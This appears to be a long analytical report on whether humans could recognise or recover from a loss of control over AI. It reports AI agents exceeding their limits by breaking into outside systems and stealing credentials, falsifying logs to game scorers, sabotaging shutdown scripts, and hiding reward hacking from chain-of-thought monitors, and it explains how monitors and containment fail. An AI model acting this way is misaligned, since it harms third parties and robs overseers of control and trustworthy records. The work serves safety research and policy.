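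Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers, from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The researchers had six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July, so they did not assess what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems afterwards.

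According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Customers lost little. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, according to the Hugging Face timeline that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

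Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Several of its security tools raised alerts, but nobody connected them while the attack was escalating, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July. When the company announced the break-in on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The next day the two companies compared stolen credentials and found they were probably investigating the same incident.

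OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. By the end of 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board and were online again.

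The response time therefore depends on which sign counts as the first usable one. OpenAI blocked the test from running on 20 July, one day after the final alarm, 23 days after the alert that on-call staff had set aside, and about eight weeks after the first sighting in late May. That first sighting was usable in principle, but the people who saw it did not have the same information as those who ran the response in July.

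Blocking the test did not fully restore OpenAI's control. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything running on the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. Although it had full authority over its own computers, it took ten days from the final alarm to find this last version. In the meantime, it had learned that agents using a different model had regained administrator access to an internal system by using material that earlier agents had left behind. Responders who remove an intruder but not what it left behind can face the same problem again, as in Gruetzemacher's example of a hidden copy that outlasts a shutdown.

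Containment disrupted OpenAI's research but did not affect its customers or products. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused part of the training of its latest models and moved staff to security work. In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, was still on hold. OpenAI called the cost and delays significant but did not quantify them. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

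The attack declined partly on its own. By the morning of 12 July, a day before Hugging Face shut the agents out, many of them had reached the end of their runs, including every coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had also found little that helped them cheat. Agents with no time limit, or with a more rewarding target, might have kept going.

### Four incidents with Claude models

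OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August. In all four, it had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test had left the connection open, so the model did not have to break out of the test environment.

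- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It copied credentials and several hundred rows of data and deleted some records. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
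- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. Anthropic identified the first three on 24 July, a day after it began its review, though the earliest of these dated from April. The two affected organisations it could reach by 30 July had not detected anything. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 test-run records, missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

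Containment was quick once the problem was detected. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day the review began and notified the three organisations four days later. By then there was little left to contain, because each run had ended by itself after 10 to 34 hours of work and the software library's automatic defences had removed the malicious package. Anthropic had to pause testing and carry out a large investigation, and the affected organisations had to repair their systems. If the models had set out to do lasting damage, they would have had months in which nobody was looking for it.

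In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In its fuller assessment in September, it blamed misalignment as well. The models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no sign that they had hidden their actions, worked with other agents or pursued goals of their own.

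When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. It is hard to know how far this improvement carries over to real systems. Anthropic also tested its monitoring tools on the original records. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced them that nothing was real. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

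Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident involving Claude besides these four. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### Why containment says little about stronger systems

Developers and victims contained the Hugging Face attack and all four Claude incidents, but five cases are a small sample. Even if 45% of such incidents escaped containment, there would be about a one in twenty chance of containing five in a row. The sample also leaves out undiscovered incidents, and Anthropic's first search shows how easily a review can miss one.

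The incidents were also easy cases because the models ran on computers their developers controlled, so stopping the right jobs stopped the agents. Anthropic says Claude never copied itself out of its test environment in the three incidents it disclosed in July. In the Hugging Face attack, agents used an outside computer as a base, but the models directing them stayed with OpenAI. No responder had to find copies of a model on strangers' machines, which would make recovery hard.

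The agents were trying to get a passing score, not to stay in control. Many of the OpenAI agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and they had falsified parts of about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. But an agent trying to mislead investigators could use the same skill to falsify the records they rely on to work out what happened.

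There are also reasons to expect better results. OpenAI and Anthropic had removed their usual safeguards for these tests. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. For the most serious alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff followed this rule under pressure, the response would take far less than 23 days.

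The incidents therefore suggest only that people can stop a misbehaving system at a bearable cost, even after a slow start, when it runs on the developer's own machines and doesn't resist. They are weak evidence about systems that hide or copy themselves, and the conclusion will apply less as the ability spreads. OpenAI expects models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Nobody can withdraw an open model by stopping jobs in one company's data centre. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

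### Stopping an AI that has spread around the world

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) imagines an AI that is spreading worldwide, can survive without human maintenance and is an imminent threat to people's survival or to the US government. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice, and finds three.

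The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which the United States would detonate nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics and power systems on the ground. Strong pulses cover a fairly small area, so Vermeer roughly estimates that reaching even a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be among the better-protected ones. Nobody could know how well this would work without trying it. It would also wreck the electricity supply people depend on, and other nuclear powers might take it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer adds that any drastic measure must hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to keep fighting it.

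Shutting down the global internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate its copies. But the internet has many redundant routes and no single owner, so a complete shutdown would be very difficult, and even a partial one would cut off essential services.

The last option is to release specialised AI that either competes with the rogue system for computing resources or hunts it down. This could do far less collateral damage, but nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated opponent, and people might lose control of the specialised AI as well.

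Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. He therefore recommends that governments coordinate before a crisis and focus mainly on preventing one. The study is preliminary and leaves out joint action by many governments and local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres. Vermeer thinks the local measures are probably essential to any overall strategy. His pessimism applies to one country acting alone, late and in a hurry, and he gives no probability of success for any option.

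In the 2026 incidents, a fairly limited response was almost sure to work, whereas in Vermeer's scenario even the most drastic responses anyone can think of might fail. Between these extremes are cases such as a system that has copied itself to a few hundred machines in several countries, but there has been no real incident of that kind to learn from. Much depends on whether the model's weights stay where the developer can reach them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, therefore advises governments to strengthen the protection of weights.

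Political barriers could make even an easy shutdown slow. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to work out who was responsible. At Hugging Face, that took a week from the end of the attack, even though both companies were American and willing to share evidence. Schneier thought the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Rival governments might not exchange stolen credentials within a day, and until they did, the government able to stop the system might not know that it was the one that had to act.

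### A chatbot that users wanted back

The case of GPT-4o concerns a developer's willingness to withdraw a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it within days after many users protested, some because they had grown attached to its manner. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

OpenAI could have switched the model off at any time, but the amount of customer goodwill it would lose by doing so changed. Public attachment delayed the retirement by about six months, until most people had moved to newer models. This is evidence against the idea that affection for an AI system makes withdrawing it permanently impossible, at least when a replacement is available. It is weaker evidence about systems that hospitals or armies depend on, because waiting for users to move away works only if they have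 an alternative and there is no urgent problem.

The alert of 27 June is a more worrying example of people not using a power they had. The staff could have stopped the hacking test that day, which would only have delayed an evaluation, but they judged that there was no need. The activity looked like a minor side effect of a test that was meant to involve hacking, and that was enough to keep them from acting, without any fondness for the model or economic dependence on it. By the definition of recoverability, which depends on what would happen if people tried to regain control, OpenAI's position that day was excellent, yet the agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

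### Countries that turned back from autocracy

No society has yet lost control to AI slowly, so the best historical comparison is the slow loss of democratic control over governments. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that rates how democratic countries are, has studied how often such losses reverse. *When autocratization is reversed* (2025) defines a "U-turn" as an episode in which a country moves towards autocracy (*autocratization*) and soon afterwards, as part of the same process, moves back towards democracy.

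Of the autocratization episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, 46% ended in a U-turn after democracy had broken down. Including episodes that began in autocracies, 102 of 198 (52%) ended in a U-turn. An earlier count covered 44 reversals that started from a democracy. In 39 of them, democracy collapsed temporarily before the recovery, and almost all of these countries became democracies again.

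These figures show that the breakdown of a democracy has often been reversible, though it looks decisive to those who live through it. The other 54% of episodes were not necessarily permanent. Some democracies stopped declining before they broke down, and V-Dem treats these separately, with Brazil and Poland among its recent examples. Some of the more recent declines may not have finished.

The figures also measure only how often countries reversed a democratic decline, not how many years or lives it took. Even if each country has a good chance of recovery, democracy can still decline worldwide if new declines begin faster than old ones are reversed. According to Democracy Without Borders' summary of V-Dem's 2026 report, 74% of the world's people now live in autocracies and only 7% in liberal democracies.

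The most important difference between these cases and AI is that rulers in all of these countries still needed people, a need that Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove. If they are right, the 46% describes recoveries that relied on leverage later generations might not have. The figure would remain a fair guide while governments still depended on their citizens, but it could become worthless soon after that dependence ended.

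If Kulveit and colleagues are right, slides towards autocracy should reverse less often in oil states than elsewhere. This is only a partial test, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and police officers. A worldwide loss of control to AI also has no historical parallel. Countries that recovered their democracy did so while other democracies could offer trade, refuge and an example, whereas a worldwide loss of control might leave no such outsiders.

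### How the cases bear on the three views

None of these cases includes a moment after which recovery became impossible. That is only weak evidence against the decisive view, because its defenders place the moment at a level of ability that no present system has reached. They can also point to the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. At that pace, a slow organisation would have very little time to respond if the attackers were trying to secure a permanent foothold. The gap between the 2026 incidents and Vermeer's scenario also suggests that a sharp threshold might lie at the point when a capable system's weights leave its developer's control, though no known incident has tested this.

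Hugging Face's investigation of the attack is the detail most relevant to the gradual view. The company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a task it says would usually take days. Commercial models refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open model from a Chinese developer on its own machines. Defenders are thus already coming to rely on AI to recover from attacks by AI. But one incident cannot show that recovery is getting harder. Researchers would have to track the effort needed to recover from similar incidents over several years. GPT-4o and the democratic U-turns both weigh against the stronger claim that slow losses are irreversible, although they happened while companies still answered to customers and governments to citizens.

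The Hugging Face attack most resembles the third view, on a small scale. For weeks, staff treated a series of signs as minor, and ordinary security mistakes at Hugging Face had gone uncorrected. Then most of the damage happened over a single weekend. Yet both companies recovered, and the attack affected only a few organisations' computers. To find out whether earlier weakening can make a shock unrecoverable, researchers would need to compare similar shocks to the same society before and after it came to depend on AI. So far, at most the first of those shocks has happened.

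## Whether a threshold could be recognised when it is crossed

Governments could safely wait and watch if they were sure to notice, in time to act, that their chance of regaining control of AI had begun to collapse. The three views differ on what governments would see.

If people lost control at one decisive moment, observers would see very little until it was too late, because a system that cooperated only until it could win would behave like one that meant well. If people lost control gradually, observers would see many signs, such as wages making up a smaller share of income, ministers relying on AI to draft laws, and staff no longer knowing how to do the work themselves. But each sign would have other explanations, and none would show when control was lost. If slow weakening ended in a sudden break, observers could measure the weakening but not predict when the break would come.

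These predictions overlap, so observing events is a poor way to settle which view is right. If the decisive view is correct, we should expect a quiet year shortly before disaster, but everyone would also expect a quiet year if no danger were near. A year of many small incidents fits the other two views equally well.

### Indications and warning

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts worked out what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops or building up equipment, and watched for it. They called this method *indications and warning*. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, propose using it to watch for loss of control of AI.

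Analysts first agree on *indicators*, behaviours that would signal danger if they occurred. They then collect *indications*, documented cases of those behaviours. The indications determine a warning level, and officials prepare a response to each level beforehand. Agreeing on the indicators early makes it harder to explain away a bad sign when it appears. So far Tkeshelashvili and colleagues have supplied the indicators, cases and levels, and plan to publish detailed countermeasures later.

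They chose seven indicators after four closed meetings in 2025 with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, plus interviews and two crisis exercises:

- **Scheming**: secretly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned.
- **Manipulation**: exploiting vulnerable users, or influencing operators to get around human control.
- **Deception**: creating false beliefs by lying or leaving out important facts.
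- **Self-preservation**: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition**: obtaining access, permissions or outside help without approval.
- **Goal misgeneralisation**: competently pursuing a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. In one experiment, an agent trained on a game whose coins always lay at the far right learned to run right, and it ignored coins in the middle.
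- **Drift**: a gradual loss of good behaviour as people use and update a model.

All seven have already appeared in experiments or in deployed systems. When Palisade Research tested resistance to shutdown, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model.

| Warning level | Evidence that would justify it |
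|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two indicators appearing together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Broken control mechanisms, ineffective corrections, harm on a large scale |

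Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to build up gradually, but their scale includes a point beyond which nobody could make a system safe again without destructive measures. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the move from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

The evidence listed for Level 4 is a poor guide to whether the threshold has been crossed. In 2025 a coding agent wiped a company's live database. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, it created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely said that nobody could undo it. They count deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case, which also involved concealment and measurable harm. Together these make up most of the evidence for Level 4, but the lie only delayed the recovery, and Stix and colleagues class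 the event as easy to contain. Rating a system too low is the more dangerous error. A system that had hidden copies of itself on thousands of machines could be beyond recovery while still rated Level 1.

All seven indicators also describe what AI systems do, so the warning level would not change if a country became unable to run its hospitals or banks without AI while every system behaved perfectly.

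Tkeshelashvili and colleagues admit three other limits. Control could be lost in a way nobody has thought of. Dangerous systems might already be in wide use by Level 4. AI systems also act faster than people, so at the highest levels there may be too little time to contain a problem after noticing it. They do not say which level applies today, though the incidents they describe in deployed systems rule out Levels 0 and 1.

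### What outsiders can see

The companies that build and run AI hold much of the evidence this method needs. Bollinger and colleagues examined how much an outsider could learn from public sources and listed 12 traces that an uncontrolled system might leave. They considered agents that escape and acquire resources, and agents that an institution deploys legitimately but that go beyond their intended role.

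The experts interviewed had most confidence in watching network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models, since an agent that depends on such a model must keep contacting one of them. An agent that runs entirely on its own hardware leaves no such trace. The most reliable behavioural sign was odd output, such as doing far more than a task required or using techniques as sophisticated as a government hacking team's for something trivial. Round-the-clock activity is a weak sign because people can easily imitate it.

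Gradual loss leaves different traces, such as procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which could show an institution handing over more and more of its work. Bollinger and colleagues think monitors should also watch how people respond to an agent, because operators check useful agents less carefully.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that users had shared publicly, and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number grew 4.9-fold over the period. Part of the growth may come from more people using AI agents or sharing what the agents do, so it does not show that the systems became almost five times as likely to scheme.

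The gradual view predicts a rising count like this, and Bollinger and colleagues call loss of control "a matter of degree, not a threshold event". But they started from that view, and the count cannot confirm it, because minor incidents could become steadily more common even if a sharp threshold lay ahead. They also acknowledge that monitoring comes too late once an agent is effectively unstoppable, which implies that some systems can cross a threshold that matters.

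### Measures of disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's influence directly, with separate measures for the economy, culture and politics.

In the economy, they would track labour's share of GDP, measure AI's share separately from that of other capital, and follow how far AI systems run large companies. The labour share is the easiest to obtain, but in their simplified model wages rise before collapsing, so the figures could look healthy until shortly before workers lost their leverage. Governments also publish economic statistics after a delay and then revise them.

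They suggest measuring AI's influence on culture by the share of what people read and watch that AI systems create or select, and by how deeply people become involved with AI companions. Volume is an imperfect measure of influence, since a million AI-written product descriptions might change nobody's values, but one persuasive companion could change its user's values a great deal.

In politics, the measures cover AI's role in making policy, running legal processes and providing security, and whether laws have become too complex to understand without AI. The last comes closest to measuring whether people could regain control. A parliament can still reject a bill drafted with AI, but its members have little basis for doing so if they cannot understand it.

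Culture and politics have no official statistic comparable to GDP, but AI companies have published a few findings relevant to the wider question. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Google was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. If that figure rose with each generation of models, it would suggest that control was requiring more resources. So far there is only one such estimate, and it is OpenAI's account of its own work.

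### OpenAI's 25 days of doubt

A company can define a threshold in advance, measure it on its own machines and still not know when a model crosses it. OpenAI divides dangerous abilities into levels. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

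- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and consultation with experts. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it said it now believed Astra met the threshold.

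Much of the work in between went into finding out what the test results meant. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

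Testers can confirm a crossing more easily than they can rule one out, because success proves that a model can do something, while failure may only mean that they gave it poor tools or too little time. The definition also leaves room for judgement, since it does not say how many systems count as "many". Astra's crossing has at least three possible dates: the unknown day in training when it gained the ability, the night of 6 August, when OpenAI began to suspect it, and 1 September, when OpenAI announced its conclusion.

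OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, without waiting to be certain that the model had crossed the threshold. A declared threshold can therefore be useful even if nobody can say exactly when it was crossed, as long as the possibility that it has been crossed is enough to trigger a response.

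Astra was also a fairly easy case, because OpenAI controlled the model and could test it as often as it liked. Crossing the threshold meant only that Astra had gained an ability, and people could still switch it off. Nobody can run a trial to find out whether humanity could still regain control of systems spread through the whole economy, so doubt about that threshold could last for years. Russell's earlier transition, when the time left becomes shorter than the time needed, would be even harder to observe, because both times have to be forecast.

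### When the gauge fails too

An observer can miss a threshold because the change that makes AI more dangerous also makes it harder to monitor. Many developers monitor models by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the chain of thought is the main clue to bad behavior.

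Google measured such a failure in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning about *reward hacking*, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

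Anyone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but the comparison run is good evidence that the penalty caused the rise in silent shortcuts.

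A good test result can be ambiguous for a related reason. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, gave in to the temptation in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may behave better, as OpenAI concludes from several kinds of test, but a model that recognised that it was being tested would have produced the same score.

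How much an unreliable alarm matters depends on how likely a crossing was to begin with. Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that AI has crossed a dangerous threshold, and their alarm sounds in 80% of cases where it has and 10% of cases where it has not. In 1,000 such situations, the alarm would sound for 16 of the 20 crossings and in 98 of the 980 cases without one. Only 16 of the 114 alarms would be real, so an alarm should raise the officials' estimate from 2% to about 14%.

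If the alarm caught only 30% of crossings, it would catch six and still sound falsely 98 times, so hearing it would raise the estimated probability of a crossing to only about 6%. In general, if π is the estimate before the alarm, *s* the share of crossings that the alarm catches and *f* the share of non-crossings in which it sounds, the estimate after the alarm is *s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π)).

The alarm's deterioration matters more when it stays silent. If the good alarm is silent, the estimated risk falls from 2% to about 0.5%, but if the weaker one is silent, it falls only to about 1.6%. Officials who didn't know their alarm had deteriorated would believe the risk was less than a third of its true size.

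A second alarm would help greatly if it failed for different reasons from the first. If two independent alarms of the better kind both sounded, the estimate would rise to about 57%. If they always sounded together because they relied on the same evidence, it would stay at 14%. This is a good reason to combine reading a model's reasoning with other methods. OpenAI also uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and automated investigators that examine its actions. It is uncertain how independently these methods fail, since training could in principle affect all of them.

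The 80% is also the figure officials are least likely to know. Engineers can light fires to measure how often a smoke detector works, but nobody has observed a permanent loss of control of AI. Staged tests can provide an estimate, although it would be too high if the system behaved differently in tests.

### Warning shots and getting used to them

A limited incident that everyone survives can make people notice a danger that statistics and tests did not make vivid. In summer 2026, for example, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the first evidence about Astra, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it now extended this to all training and testing in which its stronger models used tools. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to discover the break-ins by its own models.

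People might not recognise a threshold because they get used to warning signs. Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology's interview that people often dismiss worrying behaviour in deployed systems as "glitches", and that the most dangerous scenario is losing control too gradually to notice. Even sensible people might stop responding to alarms if most were false. At a 10% false-alarm rate, an alarm that officials checked monthly would sound falsely about once a year. In the alarm example, six out of seven alarms would be false, so an official who ignored them all would usually be right.

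Thresholds can stop alarming people in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and released it two days later. OpenAI said its new safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it initially restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities. The warning may have worked as intended, leading to a pause, repairs and a cautious release, or this may be the first step in treating the Critical level as normal. How OpenAI treats the next few models at that level will be better evidence than how it treated the first.

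Warning shots probably make recognition more likely, but mainly for dangers that resemble them. Companies learned from the 2026 break-ins to look for agents that escape their test environments, but they learned much less about models that behave well in every test, or about a society that cannot manage without AI.

### Dating a loss in hindsight

If people permanently lost control of AI, survivors might still be able to estimate when it happened. The last successful correction would give the earliest possible date, and the first serious attempt that failed would give the latest. For example, if operators retrained a system against its resistance in 2035 and a determined effort to stop it failed in 2041, the point of no return would probably lie between those years. If nobody had tried to correct or stop the system in between, survivors could not narrow the range further.

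Other records could narrow it. Server logs might show when a system first copied itself elsewhere, and staffing records when a power company lost the last people who could run its network by hand. Later tests can also reveal what earlier ones missed. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because no test for that ability existed yet. Records are useful only if they are accurate. Agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some records of their own actions, and historians might have to depend on archives that the systems had kept.

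Historians could disagree about the date of the point of no return, because it depends on who is acting, what they can do and what they would sacrifice. Even perfect records could not establish what people would have been willing to sacrifice. One historian might choose the day the system's weights leaked from its developer, and another a day years later, when governments lost the ability to stop it by cutting off power and networks together.

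People looking back may also be tempted to find a turning point where there was none. Suppose the chance of regaining control fell from 90% to 10% over 20 years, by between two and six points a year. Some year must have had the largest fall, and a historian might find a famous election or product launch in that year and call it the moment humanity lost control. Yet that event would account for at most six of the 80 points, and without it the chance would have fallen to the same level about a year and a half later. A real turning point should account for much of the total loss or be followed by a sharp change in pace.

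Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the Soviet Union as an example of people losing control of something they had created. Citizens who had supported the Bolsheviks' promises gradually gave up control of property and speech to the party, and the system came to exist mainly to preserve itself. Historians could date the loss to the seizure of power in 1917, the closing of the elected Constituent Assembly in January 1918, or the party's ban on factions in 1921. A writer in 1950 could plausibly have called any of these the point of no return, but the Soviet collapse in 1991 would have proved the writer wrong.

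## How to decide when nobody knows where the threshold is

Governments and AI companies have to decide whether to deploy a system, train a stronger one or hand another task to AI without knowing whether a threshold lies ahead. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, mostly about land, fisheries and the climate, and some of their advice applies whether control would be lost suddenly or gradually.

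### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when the value of preserving it is uncertain. People can develop wild land later, but they cannot turn developed land back into wilderness. If they expect to learn more about the land's value, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, because they can still act on what they learn. Economists call this benefit *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not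 mind taking risks.

Suppose a company has an AI system with a 10% chance of being harmful. If the company deploys it now, it will gain 10 if the system is safe and lose *L* if it is harmful. Waiting a year would reveal whether the system is safe, but lost business would cut the gain from a safe system to 7. Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1*L*, or 9 − 0.1*L*. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, because the company would not deploy a harmful system. Waiting is therefore better if *L* is more than 27.

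If *L* were 60, deploying now would be worth 3 on average, so a planner who looked only at that average would go ahead. But waiting would be worth 6.3 on average, because it loses 2.7 through delay and saves 6 by letting the planner find out before committing. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states the same rule for business investment, that a firm should commit only when the cost of deferring is greater than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

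The calculation uses a chance of harm and an estimate of *L*, which is mostly the recovery cost, but no threshold. People who expect a decisive moment and people who expect a gradual loss can therefore use the same rule and disagree only about the numbers. If nobody could ever undo the harm, *L* would be enormous. If *L* were above about 3,000, even a 0.1% chance of harm would justify the delay.

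The rule depends on what the company would learn by waiting. If a year of tests caught only 80% of harmful systems, *L* would have to be more than about 34 for waiting to be better. If the tests caught 30% or fewer, waiting would never be the best choice. The company should then deploy at once if *L* were below 90, and otherwise not deploy at all. This matters for AI because a system capable of a treacherous turn would behave well in tests. Anyone who fears such a system has little reason to want a short delay unless the tests improve in the meantime.

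The argument for caution also has theoretical exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

### When even the odds are unknown

The 10% chance of harm is the hardest number in the example to defend. Economists use the term *ambiguity* for situations where people do not know the probabilities. Suppose the company's experts agreed only that the chance was between 2% and 20%. Waiting would be better if *L* were above 147 at a 2% chance of harm, or above 12 at a 20% chance. The company could therefore decide confidently against waiting if *L* were 5, and in favor of waiting if *L* were 500. If *L* were 50, the choice would depend on how much weight it gave to the higher estimates.

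Disliking ambiguity, or unknown odds, does not always make people more cautious. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) found that it could strengthen or weaken the effect of possible tipping points on the best climate policy, though it slightly raised the best carbon tax in the paper's simulations. With AI, the danger of waiting may be as hard to estimate as the danger of going ahead, so disliking unknown odds does not by itself favour either.

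### Why safe steps teach so little

In the deployment example, the company can learn the truth without taking the risk, but the only certain way to find an unknown sharp threshold may be to cross it. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, policymakers learn from each safe rise in temperature that any threshold must be at a higher temperature. Crossing it changes the climate's behaviour permanently, even if the temperature is later lowered.

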